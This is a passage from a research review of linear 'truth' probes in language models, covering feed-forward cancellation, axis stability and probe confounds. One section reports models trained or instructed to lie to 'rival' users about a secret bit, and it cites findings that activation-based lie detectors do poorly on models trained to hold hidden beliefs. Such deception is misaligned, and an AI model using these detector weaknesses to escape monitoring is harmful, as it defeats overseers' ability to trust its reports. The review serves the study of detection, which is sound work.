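Freezing the value doesn't settle whether the feed-forward layers erase information about truth or obscure it, because freezing removes every difference between the two sentences that passes through that value, including differences in likely continuations.

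### Components that cancel earlier writes

The alternative to a truth-specific explanation is that components routinely cancel part of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. The stream has limited capacity, so removing old information could be useful whatever it is about.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented a clear case in a model with four layers. They tracked how much of one early attention head's output remained in the stream, using the ratio

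(stream · output) / |output|².

A ratio of 1 means the early head's output is fully present. The ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention, where it fell to 0.12. Six heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled about 91 per cent of the output. When Janiak and colleagues hid the early head's output from those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to that output.

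The cancellation also misled a standard attribution method. In a prompt about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", the early head appeared to promote the correct next word, "bottom", but it appeared to do so just as strongly when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text. A positive contribution from one component and a negative one from another can therefore look like evidence for and against an answer when one component is just removing the other's output.

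The cancelling components in that model were attention heads, so the result doesn't predict the sign of an FFN's reading. Later work on larger models does, because the negative similarity that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers came mainly from the MLPs, which tended to write against both the MLP and the attention before them. Attention layers tended to write in similar directions to one another. This matches Vicidomini's finding that attention supports an existing truth axis and the FFN opposes it, but Patrawala and colleagues used ordinary text that wasn't labelled true or false. Punctuation marks and line breaks were among the tokens with the most cancellation, and Vicidomini reads every sentence at its final full stop.

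The depth of the tested blocks is also consistent with this. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared each component's output with the stream it was added to in Llama 3.1 70B. After the earliest layers, components in the first half of the network mostly opposed the stream, then switched sharply to reinforcing it around the middle. Vicidomini's peaks lie between about 36 and 63 per cent of the way through the models, so many of the tested blocks are in or near the region where components normally oppose the stream. The comparison is rough because Csordás and colleagues used only ten maths problems and a much larger model.

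*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured how many directions the residual stream's variation is spread over. At the layer with the tightest bottleneck, attention increased this number and the MLP reduced it, in both models and on all three datasets.

These studies measure whole vectors, but a truth reading depends on the difference between two similar sentences. An FFN could cancel what the sentences share without changing their difference. Oskin (2026) gives a reason to expect otherwise in *Through the Looking Glass*, finding that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of the state it received. If a linear function cancels part of a vector along some direction, it cancels the same proportion of any difference along that direction, whether the difference concerns truth, sentiment or the subject of the sentence.

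Vicidomini also measured a clearly negative FFN reading on the truth axis in Phi-2. This doesn't fit so neatly, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such cancellation in Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4. The reading may have another cause, or Phi-2 may differ from its successors, since its attention and FFN run in parallel.

### The same analysis on other contrasts

The most direct way to test whether the opposition is specific to truth is to run the analysis on other concepts. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did nearly this in *From Stories to Features*. They generated pairs of stories for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception or warmth and coldness. The stories in each pair had the same setup and differed only in the concept. The difference between the average activations gave a direction for each contrast.

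For 259 of these contrasts, they measured how much each MLP in Qwen3-8B wrote along the class difference entering its block:

(v·m) / |v|²,

where v is the class difference entering the block and m is the one that the MLP writes. A value of −0.1 means that the MLP removes a tenth of the existing difference along its own direction. Because v comes from before the block, it excludes the MLP and the measurement has no self term.

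The median was negative from block 8 to block 21 of 36, and positive from block 22 onward. MLPs in the middle of the network therefore opposed a typical contrast much as Vicidomini's FFNs opposed truth. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B also had a run of negative blocks in the middle, although for these models Scherbakov and colleagues used the direction at the end of the network. The negative values appeared even though that direction contains the MLPs' own writes, which push their readings upward.

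They also tested the direction representing the situation shared by both stories in a pair, which is almost exactly orthogonal to the contrast direction. At block 10, the MLP wrote −0.096 along the shared situation and −0.098 along the contrast. By block 22, both values were positive. The MLPs weakened and then rebuilt the stories' shared topic at the same depths as the concept that distinguished them. Attention was more selective, writing 0.176 along the contrast and 0.105 along the shared situation at block 19.

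These measurements used only eight stories for each side of a contrast. Directions from two separate sets of eight have a cosine similarity of 0.39 to 0.47, so the MLPs were probably opposing, in part, details of particular stories. That would be further evidence of general cancellation.

#### Random directions again

In another experiment, Scherbakov and colleagues pushed an MLP's input a short way along a chosen direction and measured how much its output moved along the same direction. At block 10, the MLP cancelled about 34 per cent of a push in a random direction, 19 per cent along a typical concept and 8 per cent along the stream's dominant directions. In general, the MLPs cancelled less along directions in which the stream normally varies more.

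This explains why Vicidomini's random-direction control can't test whether the cancellation is specific to truth. An MLP may resist a random direction more strongly than a meaningful one, but the stream normally contains so little along any random direction that there is almost nothing to cancel, so removing the MLP's write along it has no visible effect. The control would give the same near-zero result even if the MLP cancelled truth no more than anything else.

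#### Contrasts with other signs

However, FFNs don't always write against the direction being measured. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) projected each component's contribution onto a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. The FFN contributions were generally small and spread over many layers, with clear negative values at layers 12 and 14 of Qwen3-4B. The positive values are hard to interpret because the direction was taken from a later point in the residual stream, which already includes the outputs of the components being measured.

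Near the output, the FFN's contribution is often positive. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. When the model obeyed, the FFN at layer 27 added 9.7 to the forbidden word's score and attention subtracted 1.2. When the model failed, the FFN added 12.4 and attention subtracted 0.8. The axis used for these scores came from the output weights, so containment doesn't explain the FFN's positive sign.

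*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) swapped MLP outputs between prompts in which a model chooses between sooner and later rewards. The MLPs in layers 28 to 35 mainly promoted the right answer, contrary to the initial guess that they suppressed the wrong one.

These late-layer results agree with the sign change that Scherbakov and colleagues found and with the switch to reinforcement in Llama 3.1 70B. They limit the claim to layers around or before the middle of the network, where FFNs oppose many kinds of information.

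None of these studies compares truth with another property in the same model, at the same token and in the same units. Vicidomini's method could make this comparison with few changes. One could write minimal pairs that differ in sentiment or topic, end them with the same full stop, and fit an axis for each property just before the FFN writes. One would then compare the fraction of the existing class difference that the FFN cancels, since d′ doesn't depend on the size of the cancellation. The properties should also vary by similar amounts along their axes, because the degree of cancellation depends on this. If the FFN cancelled a clearly larger fraction for truth, the opposition would be at least partly specific to truth. Given the existing evidence, truth would more likely fall within the range of the other properties.

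## What these readings say about truth inside a model

Researchers use truth axes to support three separate claims. Truth is decodable at a layer if a linear probe fitted there can distinguish new true statements from new false ones. It is lasting if the same direction continues to separate them through the rest of the network. It is used if the model's answers depend on that direction. Truth could be decodable without being lasting if the model represented it along a different direction at every layer, and it could be lasting but unused if no later component responded to that direction.

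### What containment affects

Truth can still be decoded from the residual stream despite the leakage. A held-out AUC measures how well a probe reads the whole stream, which includes the FFN's output, so the probe can legitimately use that output. Vicidomini's AUC of 0.938 on common facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B is far above the results with shuffled labels, which averaged 0.588 and stayed below 0.664 in 95 per cent of runs. The shuffled average is above 0.5 because each shuffled run also picks its best layer. On CounterFact, where the model completed only 32 per cent of a sample of prompts correctly, the AUC was still 0.792.

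A high cosine between axes fitted at two depths does not by itself show that later components maintain the direction, because the later stream includes whatever remains of the earlier one. Suppose the earlier stream contains 20 class differences of equal length, all at right angles, and the later stream contains those plus 20 more of the same length, at right angles to all the others. By the same formula as for a layer of several heads, the cosine between the two difference-of-means axes is √(20/40), or 0.71, even though none of the later differences reinforced the earlier direction, which lasted only because nothing removed it. To show that later components maintain the direction, a researcher has to project their contributions onto the earlier axis, which was fitted before those contributions were added.

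Containment can't create false evidence that the model uses the probe's axis when that evidence is a change in the model's answer, because the answer isn't a projection onto that axis.

Claims about which component builds or destroys the direction are unreliable without exclusion. Vicidomini's FFN reading in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, changed sign under exclusion. Concept-Targeted Attribution is less vulnerable because it examines only what made a concept readable, and the evidence for erosion comes from switching FFNs off, not from the sign of a projection.

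### A moving summary or a stable direction

How much the sign reversal matters depends on what we think a truth axis is. On one view, it is a statistical summary of where two classes of activations differ for one set of statements at one depth, and it moves when the statements or the depth change. If an FFN rotates the class difference, then on this view it has written against the old summary and toward the new one, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" wrote toward truth.

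Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, urges researchers not to assume that directions in activation space correspond to concepts the network uses. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the additive stream doesn't justify this assumption. Adding a vector v at one layer doesn't simply add v to every later state, because later components respond nonlinearly to the change. On this argument, a method that relies on additive directions has to be justified by its results rather than by the architecture.

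Truth axes certainly do move. Vicidomini computed the mean true–false difference separately for affirmative statements (t_A) and negated ones (t_N), and the two had a cosine of −0.415. An axis fitted on affirmative facts had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. To see why, write g = (t_A + t_N)/2 for the part the two differences share and p = (t_A − t_N)/2 for the part that flips under negation. Then

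t_A · t_N = |g|² − |p|²,

so a negative cosine means that the flipping part is longer than the shared one. If t_A and t_N are equally long, the shared part makes up only about 29 per cent of their squared length. It is still there, though: the axis along g had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

On CounterFact alone, Vicidomini's single axis scored 0.792 and a full logistic probe scored 0.854. The gap was much larger on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, where the axis fell to 0.638 and the probe reached 0.841. Vicidomini takes the extra gap to measure how much the truth direction varies with the material. Some of it could also arise because the singular vector captures a large difference between the datasets that is unrelated to truth.

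#### The case for a stable direction

Marks and Tegmark argue that language models, at sufficient scale, "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements". They saw the same kind of movement but interpret it differently. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the 70-billion-parameter model had a common direction for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that networks build increasingly abstract features with depth and scale, and that truth is one of the later ones.

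On this account, an axis fitted on narrow data mixes truth with whatever correlates with it in that data. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so association correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China", but the correlation reverses when the statements are negated. Fitting on both kinds of statement should cancel the association and leave truth. The interventions partly support this. In Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment, where 1 means full success, adding negated cities to the training data raised the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13-billion model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70-billion one. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13-billion model, which surprised Marks and Tegmark.

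Transfer across topics seems to me the better part of this case, and steering the weaker part.

A direction fitted on likely versus unlikely text classifies truth poorly but still scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length when added. So the fact that a direction changes behaviour doesn't show which concept it stands for, or that it stands for one. Hewitt expects the objection that vectors found by optimisation are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations in high-dimensional space are odd too. The objection still has some force when this result is applied to truth axes, because they come from ordinary activations and not from a search for a vector with four effects.

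Work on other properties also provides evidence for stability. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A lasting truth direction would need something like this, but the finding doesn't imply that such a direction exists. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared probes trained on different subsets of questions, at a fixed task and layer. The class-mean differences were almost identical (a median cosine of 0.99 for the least similar pair), while the logistic weights were less similar (0.82 and 0.84 in the two models). Some of the observed movement in probe directions may therefore come from the fitting method.

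*Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026) describes a position between the two views, in which a concept's direction rotates while it forms and then settles. Removing the direction at the settled layer did more damage than removing it at the layer of clearest separation in 68.8 per cent of 442 model-concept pairs, but in only 44.1 per cent of pairs involving Gemma models. If truth behaves like this, its direction may still be rotating at the peak, where Vicidomini's FFN reading depended on the frame.

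There is decent evidence that larger models have a direction for plain affirmative facts that generalizes to new topics. For negation, mixed material and early layers, "summary" is the more accurate word.

### Labels that coincide in the fitting data

In three studies from 2026, a claim about probes changes with the fitting data or with a control. None of these studies measures a component with a probe whose fit included that component, so excluding a component from the fit would not have fixed the problem in any of them.

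In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the truth and the expected answer can differ. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then asks for the bit, and the model should give the true value if the user is an ally and the opposite if the user is a rival. The model answers with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial.

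On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. The table gives the AUC for the true bit on held-out rival trials, at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
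|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, larger steps or batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the bit was still perfectly readable, so training had not taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it, as the 0.006 alone might suggest. The two models with rates near one half gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes did not invert. Aliasing allows the score to have different meanings but does not determine which one it has.

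Fitting on both kinds of trial used about 700 examples instead of 350 and included labelled rival trials. Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers, so it's unknown how much of the gain comes from separating the labels.

#### What "truth" means in the game

The prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be decoding a retained copy of the input. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation and claims only "linear recoverability at the answer position, not preserved functional belief". In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. For a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas the bit was readable by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. The delay is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived reliably in the harder version.

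The mixed-fit direction also steered answers poorly, even though the truth could be read from it. Adding it to the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the doses tested. In the instructed model, on rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 0.365 to 0.524 depending on the dose. With the ally-fitted direction, which tracked the truth much less accurately, the share ranged from 0.161 to 0.929.

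Aliasing resembles containment in that the fit determines what the score means, and new data of the same kind doesn't expose the problem. Jayabahu reports two probes in Llama-3.1-8B that were both perfect on held-out ally trials but had truth AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Because aliasing is an ambiguity in the labels, examples on which the labels disagree can resolve it. Such examples don't fix containment, because the FFN's output is a term in every one of them.

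Labelled examples of deception may also be hard to get from a suspected model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

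### What the output already reveals

A probe can also succeed by using information that is available without it. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested this for probes that predict a model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael states that this target isn't truth. The test controlled for the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its top choice, and the length of the activation vector.

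The method is partial correlation, which measures how far two quantities still vary together once a third is accounted for. If a probe's score and the loss correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.6 with the model's uncertainty, what remains is

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.22.

In GPT-2, the control reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the signal, ranging from 43.8 to 75.8 per cent. The remaining signal had some practical use. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20 per cent of answers caught about one in eight of the errors that confidence monitoring missed.

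The 60.3 per cent is not necessarily spurious. If one internal state produces both the probe's score and the model's confidence, the control removes real information that is also available elsewhere. This information would add little to a monitor, because it duplicates the output, but a researcher may still want it to find where in the network the confidence comes from.

Like the item–rest correction, the confidence control removes part of the reading that would be there anyway. The item–rest correction removes the self term, which follows from how the axis is built. Confidence, however, is computed downstream of the probed layer and isn't a term in the activations, so its overlap with the probe is an empirical correlation that could have been zero.

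For a truth probe, the corresponding control is the text's probability. Marks and Tegmark found that a statement's truth correlates with its log probability at 0.95 for their Spanish–English translations and at −0.89 for the negated versions. A probe that classifies both sets correctly can't be detecting probability alone.

### Probes that follow a persona

There is some reason to expect models to use a truth signal. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, so telling true from false helps to predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which lowered its prediction loss. This result doesn't establish whether large models rely on the direction when they answer a question.

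Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models judged 41 to 89 per cent of the period's false beliefs to be true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent at baseline. The truth probes also shifted toward "true". The paper concludes that the answer doesn't go through what the probes measure, even though the two shifts together seem to suggest that the persona changed an internal verdict, which then changed the answer.

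Removing the truth directions, however, reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 per cent. A probe fitted where the model produces its answer accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of that effect, even though its score correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94. The persona apparently changed the probe's score and the answer through largely separate routes. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less confident of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

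A persona might also make a model more likely to call any statement true. *when role playing do models believe what they say* controls for this by comparing falsehoods that people in the persona's era believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they did not believe.

The persona is a common cause of the probe reading and the thing it supposedly explains, so the two go together for a reason other than the one proposed. The same happens with containment, but there the reason is shared terms in a sum. Changing the activations used in the fit would not have revealed the common cause. Finding it required an intervention and a check of the answers.

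Ghosh's result is compatible with the steering experiments of Marks and Tegmark, because adding a direction tests whether it can change an answer, while removing it tests whether the answer normally depends on it. Jiang showed that a label can be present along several directions at once, so deleting one leaves the others. The small reductions are therefore good evidence that the answers don't depend mainly on these particular directions, but weaker evidence that truth plays no role.

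Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied the same gap in two-layer models that learn to close nested brackets, where the correct computation is known. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder tasks, but removing the direction it read from did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link. Further interventions suggested that the model used the nesting information to direct attention, so a removal with no visible effect doesn't prove that a direction is unused.
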